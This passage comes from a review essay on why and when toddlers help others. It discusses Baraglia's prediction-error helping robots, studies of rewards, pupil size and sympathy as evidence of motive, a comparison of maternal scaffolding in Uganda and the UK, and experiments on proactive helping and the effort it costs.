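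- $T$ is how long the current step usually takes, and $t$ is the time since it began, both in seconds.
- $\beta$ is 0 until $t$ exceeds $T$, and 1 after that, so there is no error while the person is still on schedule.

When the error exceeds 0.6, the program performs the predicted step itself. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada chose this threshold by trial.

Suppose the program sees someone reach for a ball. Reaching usually takes 2 seconds, and the program predicts a grasp with a probability of 0.8, having seen that grasp four times. The experience term is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 0.98, so the error can reach at most about 0.785. To pass 0.6, the time term has to reach 0.6 ÷ 0.785, or 0.764, which happens 1.44 seconds after the grasp was due. The program therefore acts about 3.4 seconds after the reach began. If it had seen the grasp only twice, it would act after about 4.0 seconds. If it had seen it once,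 the experience term would be 0.63 and the error would never exceed 0.51, so the program would never act.

The formula also keeps the program from acting when it cannot predict the next step. If two next steps are equally likely, $P$ is 0.5, and the error never reaches 0.6, however long the program waits or however much experience it has.

Baraglia and colleagues trained the program at five levels, from four actions shown once each to fourteen actions shown four times each. They then gave it actions that failed because an object was out of reach or something was in the way.

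| Training | Average highest prediction error | Acted | Average delay before acting | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, once each | 0.377 | 9.52% | 10.4 s | 0% |
| 6 actions, twice each | 0.555 | 33.33% | 9.7 s | 7.14% |
| 8 actions, twice each | 0.662 | 45.24% | 6.8 s | 11.90% |
| 12 actions, three times each | 0.765 | 49.99% | 4.3 s | 16.66% |
| 14 actions, four times each | 0.763 | 54.76% | 3.6 s | 19.04% |

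With the most training, the program acted on 54.76% of the failed actions and helped in 19.04%. These percentages fit a test of 42 failed actions, with the program acting on 23 and helping on 8. So even at its best, about two-thirds of the program's own actions did not help.

Baraglia and colleagues attributed 23.3% of the failures to help to wrong predictions. In the other 76.7%, the program correctly predicted the person's next step, but doing that step was not the way to help. In these cases, the program inferred the person's goal well enough but did not infer how to help them achieve it. For example, when a man reaches for a ball and can't get it, his next step would be to grasp it. If the program grasps the ball, its prediction error disappears, but the man still doesn't have the ball.

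### What the program can tell us about infants

The program shows that helpful acts can come from a rule that makes no reference to anyone's welfare, so a scientist cannot infer a wish to help from a single helpful act. Baraglia and colleagues also conclude that recognising and predicting actions is necessary for the error that prompts help. This is true of their program because they built it that way, but an infant might come to help in some other way. The program also gets better with experience, as older children do, but so does almost anything that learns, so this is weak evidence that infants learn in the same way.

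The simulation also leaves out much of what an infant has to do. The program receives words such as "reach for" and "ball" as input, so it never has to find a ball or an arm in a moving scene.

The program did badly with objects out of reach, which Baraglia and colleagues give as the reason for its low score at the second level of training. Yet children help earliest and most reliably with these tasks. The 14-month-olds handed over the marker but did not reliably open the cabinet, whereas a program that copies the next step should do better with the cabinet, because opening the door is both what the man would do next and what would help him. This reverses the children's order, so infants probably don't help the way the program does. Bridgers and Gweon describe out-of-reach help as simply re-enacting the man's reach, but the child also has to give the object away, as the program's failures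 bring out.

Baraglia and colleagues suggest that infants manage this either by taking the other person's point of view or by predicting results instead of actions. *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015) develops the second idea. The robot would expect a state, such as the ball being in contact with the man's hand, and would treat the hand as one more object. Bringing the ball to the hand would then remove the error, whoever does it. The paper presents this as a proposal and reports no experiment to support it.

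Even in this version, the helper has to expect the right state. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), 51 two-year-olds fetched the object an adult needed rather than another that would have restored the scene equally well. A child who only wanted the scene restored would have had no reason to prefer either object.

### Later robots

In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, Baraglia (2016) rebuilt the model so that the robot learns from its own actions instead of by watching other people's. He also dropped the experience term $O$ and set the threshold at 60% of $P$ instead of a fixed 0.6. Because $P$ now appears on both sides of the comparison, it cancels out. The robot therefore acts about 0.9 seconds after a step is overdue, however unsure it is of its prediction, which removes the caution in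 the 2014 formula. In a new simulation with seven failed actions, the robot helped more often than chance once it had learned three actions, but it still often took the object for itself.

He then ran the model on an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, with five people from his laboratory who did not know about the study. A toy car and a marker lay on a table. By trying things out, the robot had learned that it could push the car and cover the marker, and that covering the car or pushing the marker did nothing. When a participant reached for the car as if to push it, or for the marker as if to cover it, and then stopped, the robot finished the action in 80% of cases with the car and 100% with the marker, after about five seconds. In one failure, a participant gave up and began something else, but the robot still carried out the action it had first predicted.

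These are high scores, but the tasks don't test the robot's main weakness. In these tasks, the robot's own next step is always the right help, because it doesn't matter who pushes a car as long as it moves. No task required the robot to pass anything to someone. Baraglia accepts that the results cannot prove his hypothesis about infants and offers them as a guide for new experiments.

*Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Imre, Oztop and colleagues, 2018) adds affordances to the 2016 journal version of Baraglia's model. Affordances are the actions that an object allows, such as grasping a ball or putting something into a basket. A two-armed Baxter robot learned them by pushing and grasping 28 objects in 417 scenes and recording what happened. It uses them both to infer the person's goal and to plan help. If a hand carrying a ball moves towards a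 basket and a cup lying on its side, the robot expects the ball to go into the basket, because a ball put on top of the cup would make it tumble.

The robot predicts an effect, such as the ball being inside the basket, and steps in when the person's hand stops making progress towards it. It then makes its own plan to bring the effect about, which need not resemble what the person was doing. In one test task, the person had to put a toy tomato into a box that was out of reach. If the person holds the tomato where the robot can get it, the robot takes it and puts it in the box. If not, the robot pushes the box towards the person, who can then finish the task. This is close to the 2015 proposal, and a robot that only copied the next step could not do it.

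Imre tested the system himself in 24 random arrangements of objects, and people new to the robot then tried ten tasks each. The researchers showed half of the newcomers no video of the robot putting things into containers, and the other half no video of it stacking things, to check whether people would expect help they had never seen. Imre and colleagues conclude that people used the robot's help.

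Their robot can choose between several ways of helping, but in these tests the problem was always that something the person wanted to get or use lay too far away. The robot did not have to work out whether a tool was broken or the person was using it wrongly, as the two- and three-year-olds did with the music toys.

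## Why toddlers help, and how far upbringing matters

A robot passes someone a cup because its software contains a rule for when to act, but a toddler who picks up a stranger's marker has no programmed rule, so the child's help needs another explanation. We can't infer the motive from the act alone, since even Baraglia's program sometimes helped. We can tell little from the child's face either. Toddlers show no particular emotion, such as sympathy, when they clear an obstacle out of someone's way, as Hepach points out in *Prosocial Arousal in Children* (2017).

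### Four explanations of the same act

Warneken, Tomasello and Hepach think toddlers help because they care how the other person is doing. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2013) give three reasons in *A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation*. Toddlers help without rewards, so something about helping must matter to them. They are more inclined to help people they feel sympathy for, so what matters has to do with the person. And they care more that the person gets help than that they provide it themselves, so they are not after credit. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) adds that infants of 14 to 18 months are very probably not thinking about returned favors or reputation. On this account, upbringing shapes a tendency that is already there.

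A child could also understand what the man wants and help him without caring about his welfare. A child who watches him reach for a marker may come to want it in his hand, as if the goal were their own. Psychologists call this goal contagion. Baraglia's program is a mechanical version of this idea. A simpler possibility is that the child wants to put things back where they belong, which requires no understanding of anyone's goal.

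Another possibility is that toddlers like to take part in whatever adults are doing. Carpendale, Kettner and Audet (2015) raised it in *On the nature of toddlers' helping: helping or interest in others' activity?* If they are right, picking up the marker is a way to join in. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, find this idea especially convincing because adults encourage infants from early on to join in shared activities. Children may then come to enjoy both the company and succeeding at what the adult asked for.

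Finally, parents may train children to help by asking, coaxing, insisting and praising, and the children later do for strangers what worked at home. The strongest version of this view is that toddlers start out caring only about themselves and help for what they get in return. *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK*, by Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues, describes a milder view held by the psychologist Audun Dahl. In his view, infants may be naturally inclined to help, but the requests they hear and the chores they share determine whether that inclination fades, holds steady or grows.

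The four explanations lead to different expectations, though not on every test:

| If toddlers help mainly because they... | Giving them toys for helping should... | When someone else helps first, they should be... | Feeling sympathy for the person should... |
|---|---|---|---|
| care about the person | be unnecessary, and may do harm | content | increase helping |
| have taken over the person's goal | be unnecessary, and may do harm | content | make no difference |
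| like joining in | be unnecessary, and may do harm | disappointed to miss a turn | make little difference |
| have learned that helping pays | increase helping | disappointed to miss the reward | make little difference |

Rewards therefore test only the idea that toddlers help because they gain from it. The results when somebody else steps in distinguish the motives in the first two rows from those in the last two. Sympathy is the best test of whether a child cares about the person or has taken over the person's goal. A child may also have several of these motives at once, in which case no experiment will identify a single motive as the explanation.

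### Toys as payment

Offering a reward does not make toddlers more helpful at the time. In the reaching experiment from *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, 36 children aged 18 months each had ten chances to hand a woman her pen, and half of them could earn toy cubes for a game they liked. The cubes made no difference to how often they helped. The children were split into four groups by whether the woman reached for the pen and whether they could earn cubes. Each group had only nine children, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

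Rewards can also reduce later helping. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) describes a two-stage experiment in which a woman at a desk dropped pens, paper balls and similar objects and tried unsuccessfully to reach them. The first stage continued until each child had helped five times. In one group, the woman exchanged a cube for the object, saying, "For this, you get a cube." The children could use the cubes to work a machine that made a jingling sound. She thanked and praised the second group, and took the object from the third without a word.

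In the second stage she gave nothing to anyone, and each child had nine more chances to help. Because toddlers in a trial run had helped nearly every time, the researchers also put a toy with lights and music in the opposite corner, so children had to leave it to help. Children who had received cubes helped in 53% of trials, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and 89% for those who had received no response. The differences between the cube group and each of the others were statistically significant (p = 0.02 against praise and p < 0.01 against no response). Only two children stopped helping altogether, both from the cube group.

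Warneken and Tomasello explain this by an effect already known from older children. In a 1973 experiment, children of three to five who enjoyed drawing lost some of their interest after drawing for a reward. They seem to have come to see drawing as a means to the reward, so they had less reason to draw without it. If rewards reduce toddlers' helping in the same way, the toddlers must have had some reason of their own to help before they received any cubes. That is good evidence against the idea that toddlers help only to earn things.

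If toddlers lose interest in helping after being rewarded, that is not evidence that they had helped out of kindness. Rewards can also reduce children's interest in drawing, which nobody considers altruistic. A toddler who helps because joining in is fun, or because an unfinished action bothers them, could lose interest in the same way.

The children were also unusually keen to help. Warneken and Tomasello started with 54 and excluded 18: eight would not leave their parent, five never helped and five helped fewer than five times. The researchers accept that rewards might do some good for children with little inclination to help. With 12 children per group, the true size of the drop in helping is uncertain.

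A more ordinary explanation for the drop is that the woman had set up a trade and then stopped giving rewards, and the toddlers may have refused to go on out of something like annoyance. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016) gives some reason to doubt this. Children who had received rewards for sharing equally later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing, and the researchers report that the children were not just retaliating against their partner for ending the rewards. But these children were older, and sharing requires a greater sacrifice than passing a pen, so the result supports Warneken and Tomasello only indirectly.

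The 36 toddlers were all German, and the effect may also depend on where children grow up. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Giner Torréns and Kärtner in which German 18-month-olds helped less if their mothers used material rewards, but Indian children of the same age showed no such pattern.

Praise had no reliable effect on how much toddlers helped. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarizes related experiments in which toddlers helped as much whether or not anyone was watching, and whether or not the person thanked them. Preschoolers and adults respond to an audience, so the wish to look good probably develops later.

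### Measuring pupils

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, used pupil size to study children's motives without relying on what the children chose to do. In constant light, pupils widen when a person is aroused, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers reasoned that if seeing someone in need arouses a child, the arousal should ease once the need has gone. A child who wants credit should calm down only after helping in person, while a child who wants the person to get help should calm down whoever provides it.

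The 36 children were all about two years old. Each looked through the window of a large play house, where a screen fitted into the frame showed a man stacking cans or drawing a picture. He dropped the last can or his crayon and reached for it. The children next watched moving bubbles while a device below the window measured their pupils. A parent then carried the child into the house, where the same man sat reaching for the same object.

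For 12 children, the parent then let go, and ten of the children handed over the object. For another 12, the parent held the child back and nobody helped. For the last 12, the parent also held the child back, but a second adult picked up the object for the man. Finally, the children went back to the window and saw the bubbles again. The researchers calculated how much wider each child's pupils had become since the first measurement.

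Children's pupils widened by an average of 11% when nobody had helped the man, and by 4% when either the child or another adult had helped him get his object. The 11% differs reliably from both 4% figures (p = 0.02 and p = 0.006). Pupils widened in all three groups, so the common description of this result as arousal falling once the man gets help is inaccurate.

Hepach and colleagues conclude that the children wanted the man to be helped and did not need to be the helper. Dislike of being held back does not explain the children's arousal, because parents also held back the children who saw another adult help, and those children were calm. The design also rules out one version of goal contagion, in which the children wanted to see the finished tower or picture. Once the man had the can or crayon, he only looked at it and leaned back, and never finished his tower or picture, so children with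 that wish should have stayed aroused in every group. The children might still have wanted only to see the can or crayon in his hand.

That last possibility is one of several that Pletti and colleagues raise. Pupils also widen with attention, surprise and mental effort, so the children who saw no help may just have been keeping an unfinished scene in mind. Or they may have been excited because they could still join in, whereas the other two groups had either already done so or lost the chance.

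The idea of a chance that has passed fits this experiment, but it does not fit well with another that Pletti and colleagues discuss. In that study, two- and three-year-olds believed they had spilled water on an adult's playground. Some handed the adult a towel. Others were reaching for the towel when another person took it and handed it over, and the pupils of this second group stayed wider. Pletti and colleagues suggest that these children were frustrated at missing their turn, particularly after getting the first task wrong.

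When someone else steps in, a child who likes joining in might be either calm or upset because the chance has gone. An explanation that fits both results is hard to test. Hepach's side has a similar difficulty. The researchers attribute the wide pupils in the towel experiment to guilt, which gives the child a reason to make amends in person. That is plausible, but it means the claim that children are content whoever helps holds only when the child did not cause the trouble. Pletti and colleagues go further and call the result direct evidence against a purely other-directed motive. It does at least show that toddlers sometimes want to put things right themselves.

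The third experiment is more of a problem for the idea that toddlers care about the person. In it, 51 two-year-olds tended to fetch the object an adult needed, as described in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, and those whose pupils had widened more acted sooner. But according to Pletti and colleagues, only six of the 12 objects on the floor belonged to the adult's task. Children's pupils were equally wide whether they first picked up a needed object or one of the others. In both groups, children with wider pupils acted faster, and children kept picking things up after the needed objects had run out. Pletti and colleagues take this as a sign that the wide pupils reflected arousal about playing with the adult.

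A second experiment in the same paper, with 64 children, is more consistent with concern as the motive. The children's arousal rose when they watched one adult need something and another respond in the wrong way, but not in a control version with no people in need. The children had no part to play in either scene, so a missed chance to join in cannot easily explain the difference. A preference for tidiness cannot easily explain it either, but surprise at the odd response might.

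Hepach and colleagues changed the method from one study to the next, so no result has been directly replicated. Pletti and colleagues suggest two further control conditions, one in which the child can interact with the adult without helping and one in which nobody makes a request. Either would be more informative than more pupil measurements taken with the old method.

### Does it matter who needs help?

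If toddlers only want to see goals reached, it should not matter whose goals they are. Hepach and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello in which children of 18 and 25 months were more likely to help a person they felt sympathy for. This is the most direct evidence that goal contagion is not the whole explanation. But toddlers also help cheerful strangers who have dropped a pen. Sympathy may add to an existing motive, and the experiment does not show what that motive is.

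Pletti and colleagues also object that most children in these studies needed several hints before they acted, so the adult prompted the help. This is true of some experiments but not of the standard out-of-reach tasks. In the reward experiment, 78% of the helping came in the first 15 seconds, before the woman had spoken to the child or looked up. In Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, an experimenter visited 18-month-olds at home, dropped her pen and avoided eye contact throughout. For the first 15 seconds she was only supposed to look at the pen and say "my pen" a few times. When she followed this procedure, 84% of the children who helped did so before she reached for the pen. It is hard to call this obeying a request, though a toddler might hear "my pen" as one.

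The same study indicates how common helping is at this age. Of the 151 Israeli children who took part, 147 did so at 18 months.

| Problem, at 18 months | Children who helped |
|---|---|
| The experimenter dropped her pen | 52.5% |
| The experimenter could not find a ball that was in plain view | 52.5% |
| Either of these | 72% |
| The mother pretended to hurt her finger and cried | 37% |
| The experimenter pretended to hurt her knee and cried | 10% |
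| The experimenter had no snack and the child had plenty | 37% |

About a quarter of the children helped with both the pen and the ball. The 72% is lower than the 22 out of 24 in the 2006 experiment, but the children in that experiment had five tasks in which they could help, rather than two.

In the table, five times as many toddlers returned a stranger's pen as tried to comfort the same stranger when she cried. This is awkward for the view that toddlers help out of concern, because we would then expect them to respond to her crying at least as often. The usual reply is that comforting is harder, since a dropped pen shows the child exactly what to do and a sore knee does not. That reply is reasonable, and it agrees with the previous section's argument that working out how to help is often the difficult part. But it also means that the low rate of comforting is not evidence for or against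 concern.

Children who helped with the practical problems were also somewhat more likely to comfort others (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This suggests some shared motive or ability, though Dunfield found no such link in her experiment with two- to four-year-olds. Practical helping at 18 months barely predicted practical helping at 36 months (a correlation of 0.15, which could be due to chance). Each score came from only two tasks, so measurement noise may hide a stronger connection.

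### Playing together and moving in time

If toddlers help in order to join in, as some think, shared play should make them more helpful. The importance of the warm-up game in laboratory studies fits this view, but the game also gets the child used to the room, makes them less afraid of the stranger and teaches them that objects pass back and forth.

Earlier research suggested that infants might be more helpful after moving in time with another person. Todoriki, Yu and Myowa (2026) tried to repeat and extend this finding with 15-month-olds in *Revisiting the Prosocial Effect of Interpersonal Synchrony in Infants*. Each infant did helping tasks before and after taking part in movement that was either in time or out of time with another person. Testing twice lets researchers measure the change in each child, so a group that happens to contain more helpful infants does not distort the result.

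In Todoriki and colleagues' study, moving in synchrony had no significant effect on helping. They list the COVID-19 pandemic, during which the study took place, and the limits of their method as possible reasons. The size of the effect was related to how readily the infants became upset or fearful in everyday life, but they call that analysis preliminary. This null result makes the earlier findings less secure than they looked, but it does not show that synchrony never matters.

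Even a clear success would have been weak evidence about why infants help. People help those they like, and moving in time with a partner might make an infant fonder of the partner, which would increase both concern and the wish to play.

### Preferring helpers is something else

Some researchers have asked whether infants like helpful characters before they can help anyone themselves. In a 2007 experiment, Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character who tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character then helped the climber and a third hindered it, and infants tended to prefer the helper. This preference looked like a very early sense of good and bad behavior, but later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results.

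*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a joint study by 37 laboratories on five continents, which published their plan in advance and followed the same procedure. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the results of 567. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison scene, characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of the infants preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance, or from the other.

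The study lost data from 451 infants, which is a lot, but the remaining sample is large enough to make a strong preference in this scene unlikely. The researchers conclude that the effect is weaker than people had thought, develops later, or doesn't exist.

None of this undermines the experiments in which toddlers help. The infants by the hill had to judge what one character did to another and then pick a favorite, while the 18-month-old with the marker only had to see what the man wanted and act on it. The toddlers were also at least several months older, and the evidence that they help comes from comparisons with control conditions, which don't depend on the hill experiment. A child could quickly return a dropped marker without having any opinion about who else is helpful.

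The replication does matter for the broader claim that humans are born with a liking for helpfulness from which their own helping grows. Anyone who relied on the hill experiment for that claim now needs other evidence. Woo's findings about how infants judge helpers came from a different scene, with toys in boxes, so the replication does not undermine them. But they come from far smaller groups and are also worth repeating in other laboratories.

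### What parents add

*Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior* (Gross, Drummond and colleagues, 2015) combined data from five earlier studies on 325 American children aged 18 to 30 months. Parents filled in questionnaires about how much they encouraged their child to help and talked about other people's feelings. Children whose parents did more of this were more likely to help a stranger with a practical problem in the laboratory. Helping was not related to parents' ratings of the child's shyness and fearfulness, or to how well the child understood feelings.

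However, the same parents had children who shared less. Gross and colleagues suggest that parents try harder when a child is reluctant to share. If so, the child's behavior is influencing the parents. Children could also influence how often parents ask for help, but in this case a toddler who likes to help may get more requests.

Experiments avoid that problem, but the few results are mixed. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) summarize a 2013 study by Warneken and Tomasello in which a parent's presence and encouragement did not increase toddlers' helping in the laboratory, and they contrast it with Dahl's work on helping at home. A 2017 experiment by Dahl and colleagues is titled *Explicit scaffolding increases simple helping in younger infants*, where scaffolding means the ways adults prompt, request and support a child's helping. Both findings can be true if encouragement matters most while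 helping is new. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues review work that fits this explanation. Parents who encouraged helping when their infant was 13 to 15 months old had more helpful children three to five months later, while later in development praise and rewards sometimes went with less helping.

### Mothers and infants in Uganda and the UK

*Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of scaffolding across cultures. It followed 273 infants and their mothers in a farming community in rural Uganda where most families grow their own food, in the Ugandan city of Mbarara, and in the English city of Durham and nearby towns. The researchers tested the infants at 16 months, and 221 of them again at 22 months.

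The researchers measured two kinds of helping. They tested requested helping only at 16 months. The mother sat with her child on a mat with a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve in the corners and an empty box in the middle. She had three minutes, plus an optional fourth, to get the child to put the objects in the box without touching anything herself. The score was the number of objects in the box. To test unrequested helping, an experimenter dropped cups while building a tower, then dropped a bottle and its lid, and reached for each item for up to 30 seconds. Each infant had five chances to hand something back, and the experimenter never thanked them.

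Observers also rated the mothers' manner during the box task on two scales from 0 to 3. Assertive scaffolding means asking seriously and insistently, repeating the request and bringing a distracted child back to the task. Deliberate scaffolding means asking nicely, pleading and giving reasons, such as wanting the cup for a drink.

| | Rural Uganda | Urban Uganda | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants at 16 months | 49 | 162 | 62 |
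| Infants at 22 months | 48 | 135 | 38 |
| Place of testing | Outdoors at home | Indoors at a primary school | Indoors at home |
| Mothers who expected help from their 16-month-old | 89% | 98% | 54% |
| Average assertive scaffolding | 2.06 | 1.77 | 1.23 |
| Average deliberate scaffolding | 0.37 | 0.19 | 2.61 |
| Requested helping | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Unrequested helping | Highest | Lower | Lower |

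Rural Ugandan infants gave much more unrequested help than infants in the Ugandan city or the UK. The researchers estimate that if a British infant had a 50% chance of handing back an object, a comparable rural Ugandan infant would have a nearly 80% chance. Infants in the Ugandan city did not differ reliably from those in the UK (p = 0.397), although the paper's abstract presents the result as a difference between Uganda and the UK.

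When the mother asked, the order reversed, and British infants put more objects in the box than infants at either Ugandan site. Vreden and colleagues suggest that tidying toys into a box is a familiar game for British families, while Ugandan mothers ask for help with real chores. If they are right, the box task partly measures practice with that kind of game.

Within each site, the infants of more assertive mothers helped more, both in the box task and with the experimenter's cups. One extra point of assertiveness would raise a 50% chance of returning an object to about 60% for unrequested help and about 69% for requested help. The link with unrequested help is more interesting because the infant was helping a visitor who had not insisted on anything. That link did not differ reliably between the sites or between the two ages.

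Deliberate scaffolding was so rare in Uganda that the researchers could test its effect only in the UK, where it made no detectable difference to either kind of helping. This is weak evidence that pleading and explaining have no effect, because there were only 62 British mothers and nearly all of them scored high on the scale, which left little variation to compare.

Mothers' assertiveness explains little of the difference in helping between the places. British mothers were the least assertive, yet their infants did the most requested helping. The figures for unrequested helping are already adjusted for assertiveness. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that assertiveness accounts for only about a fifth of the gap between the rural Ugandan and British infants.

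Mothers' values do not explain the difference either. A questionnaire measured how much they stressed obedience and ties to others compared with independence. Mothers in the Ugandan city stressed obedience and ties the most, yet their infants helped less than the rural infants. Rural infants may help more because their households depend on children's work, but Vreden and colleagues did not formally analyze such conditions.

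The design has several limits:

- It is correlational. Insistent mothers may make infants more helpful, but willing infants may also encourage mothers to insist, and something else about the family could affect both.
- The researchers did not preregister it. They had not recorded their hypotheses and analysis publicly beforehand, which leaves more room for choices that favor a result.
- The settings differed. City infants in Uganda did the tasks in a school, away from home, and may have been warier of the experimenter than the rural infants in their own yard. That could account for some of the difference between the two Ugandan sites.
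- The helping tasks, as the paper describes them, had no control condition, so some infants may simply have enjoyed handing things to visitors.
- Many British families dropped out. Only 38 of the 62 infants returned at 22 months, against 48 of 49 in rural Uganda.

The result for rural Uganda has some independent support. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues compared 39 infants from the same rural district, Masindi, with 43 from York. At 18 months, the Ugandan infants were more likely to help in an out-of-reach task, and often quicker, whether the adult was their mother or an experimenter. Vreden and colleagues report that more than 85% of the Ugandan mothers in that study expected help from an 18-month-old, compared with 35% of the English mothers.

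But the predictors of helping differed between the two places. In York, infants helped more if their mothers reported using more ways of encouraging it, such as asking, showing and rewarding. In Masindi, infants helped more if their mothers had put more weight on obedience and family ties when the child was 11 months old. Neither link held in the other country. These results may differ from the later study's partly because Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues asked mothers what they did, whereas Vreden and colleagues watched them.

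Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues review three cross-cultural comparisons, which show no consistent difference between Western and non-Western children. Infants in Canada, India and Peru helped about equally at 18 months, but at 24 months the Canadian children helped most. Indian 18-month-olds helped an experimenter more than German ones did. Children of 18 to 30 months in a German city, a Brazilian city and rural Brazil helped an experimenter equally often, but the German children did the most in a task with their mothers.

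The 2026 study by Vreden and colleagues adapted the last of these, a 2016 study by Köster and colleagues, and Köster worked on both. In the 2016 study, children of insistent mothers gave more unrequested help only in rural Brazil, and children of mothers who asked politely and explained were more helpful only in Germany. The 2026 study found neither pattern. Its infants were younger, and it counted objects in a box, whereas the earlier study rated how promptly children obeyed. Testing whether insisting works would require asking some mothers to insist and others to explain, then comparing their children. Vreden and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

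## Deciding whether and when to step in

A toddler who sees what an adult wants, knows how to get it and is willing to help still has to decide whether to act now. The decision depends on whether the adult has a problem, whether they want someone else to solve it, and whether the help is worth the effort. In most of the experiments so far, the adult made the decision easier by stretching out an arm or naming the problem. People don't give such cues about problems they haven't noticed, as when they leave the house without their phone.

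### Accidents the adult has not noticed

*Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents* (Warneken, 2013) tested whether children who were busy with something else would help an adult who dropped an object without noticing. Children left what they were doing to help more often than when the adult had dropped the object on purpose, and they did so increasingly between 21 and 31 months. But an adult who drops something on purpose also knows where it is, so this comparison did not separate what the adult knew from what the adult wanted. In a second experiment, the adult missed the accident in both versions, and only the adult's earlier behavior differed. Two-year-olds still helped more when that behavior suggested that the adult would want the object back.

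Aime, Broesch and colleagues repeated this procedure in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu (*Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*, 2017). A woman tidies cans and paper into a basin while the child plays nearby. Twice, a can crashes to the floor. Half of the children hear her say "Oh no, my can fell!" and see her pick it up, and the others hear "I don't need that one" and see her leave it. She then tidies a second table, and three more cans roll off it while she carries on as if nothing had happened. The child has less than five seconds to respond to each can. The whole sequence runs twice, giving the child six chances to help.

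In Warneken's study, a can fell by accident and a woman didn't notice. According to Aime and colleagues, 33% of the children helped at least once at 22 months, 50% at 25 months and 75% at 28 months. By 25 months, children picked up the can only if the woman had wanted the earlier cans back. The accident and her failure to notice it were the same in both versions, so those children must have used what they remembered of her earlier behavior.

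In Vanuatu, five of the ten children who had seen the woman retrieve her can helped at least once, one of them by pointing at the can. None of the nine children in the control condition helped (p = 0.033). When the woman later dropped a crayon and reached for it, eight of the ten helped, and again none of the nine did. Help was more common when she reached, as in earlier studies, but she had also played with the children again before that test, which may have made them more willing. The study tested only 19 children, aged two to five and almost four on average, so it shows that children there can help unasked but provides little evidence about when they begin.

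A child who has just watched someone pick up a can may copy the action. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* describes an experiment that makes copying a less likely explanation for helping. An adult set out objects such as toy animals or cans while 48 children aged 18 months watched. All of the children saw the last object standing in its place for five seconds. The adult then picked it up and told two groups that it belonged there, but told the third, "I'm not going to put it here." A colleague called, and the adult left the object on the edge of the table. Someone outside the room then pulled a hidden string to make it fall.

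Over the first two trials, 12 of 16 children put the object back when the adult had left the room, 10 of 16 did when the adult was present but facing away, and 4 of 16 did when the adult did not want the object there. The difference between 12 and 4 is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the difference between 10 and 4 falls just short of significance (p = 0.073). A child who only copied would have put the object back in all three groups, although the adult's last gesture also differed between groups.

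These 18-month-olds helped more often than Warneken's 22-month-olds, the opposite of what we would expect if only age mattered. The most likely reason is that their task was easier. The adult had just shown them where the object belonged, and they had 30 seconds to act, while Warneken's children had to look up from a toy and work out the problem in a few seconds. Younger toddlers who do not help in the can task may therefore be slow to recognize the problem rather than unwilling to help.

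### Before anything has gone wrong

Toddlers sometimes help before a mistake happens. *Eighteen- and 24-month-old infants correct others in anticipation of action mistakes* reports that infants pointed to an object's true location when an adult was about to look for it in the wrong place. They did not point when the adult had watched the object being moved and so knew where it was, or when the adult did not mean to fetch it and so had no use for the information.

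In *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013) tested 84 infants aged 12 and 18 months. The infants pointed out an unpleasant object hidden in an adult's way. They pointed significantly less often when the object was pleasant or when the adult had seen someone put it there.

Pointing suits an uncertain helper because it takes almost no strength and the adult can ignore it. If a child fetches an object the adult did not want, the adult has to put it back, but a mistaken warning only makes the adult glance over.

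### Is it worth the effort?

Warneken (2015), in *Precocious Prosociality*, reviews experiments in which toddlers climbed over obstacles or left an enjoyable activity to help someone. But Bridgers and Gweon describe work by Sommerville and colleagues in which toddlers were less likely to help if they had to carry a heavy object rather than a light one, and more likely to carry the heavy one as their strength and coordination developed.

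*Toddlers' Helping Behavior Is Affected by the Effortful Costs* (Radovanovic, Solby and colleagues, 2025) tested this more broadly with 48 Canadian children aged 21 to 36 months. Each of four tasks made helping harder in a different way, by giving children a heavier object to lift, more to keep in mind, more steps to carry out, or something harder to push. When helping took little effort, children were more likely to help, helped more readily, and helped in ways that put the other person's need first.

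With easy tasks, a child's age did not predict whether they helped. With hard tasks, older children helped more, and so did children for whom the task took less effort. Age and effort each predicted helping separately, so something else that changes with age must matter too, such as persistence or a better understanding of the problem, unless the measure of effort missed part of the difference.

In *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior*, Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014) gave 45 four-year-olds the chance to help an adult get a reward out of an unfamiliar box. They told some children that helping would lose them the reward, some that it would win them the reward, and others nothing about the consequences. The researchers expected the children who stood to lose the reward to help less often and more slowly, but these children did not. This result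 differs from the heavy-box finding but does not contradict it, because losing a prize is different from lifting a heavy box and these children were older. With 45 children in three groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

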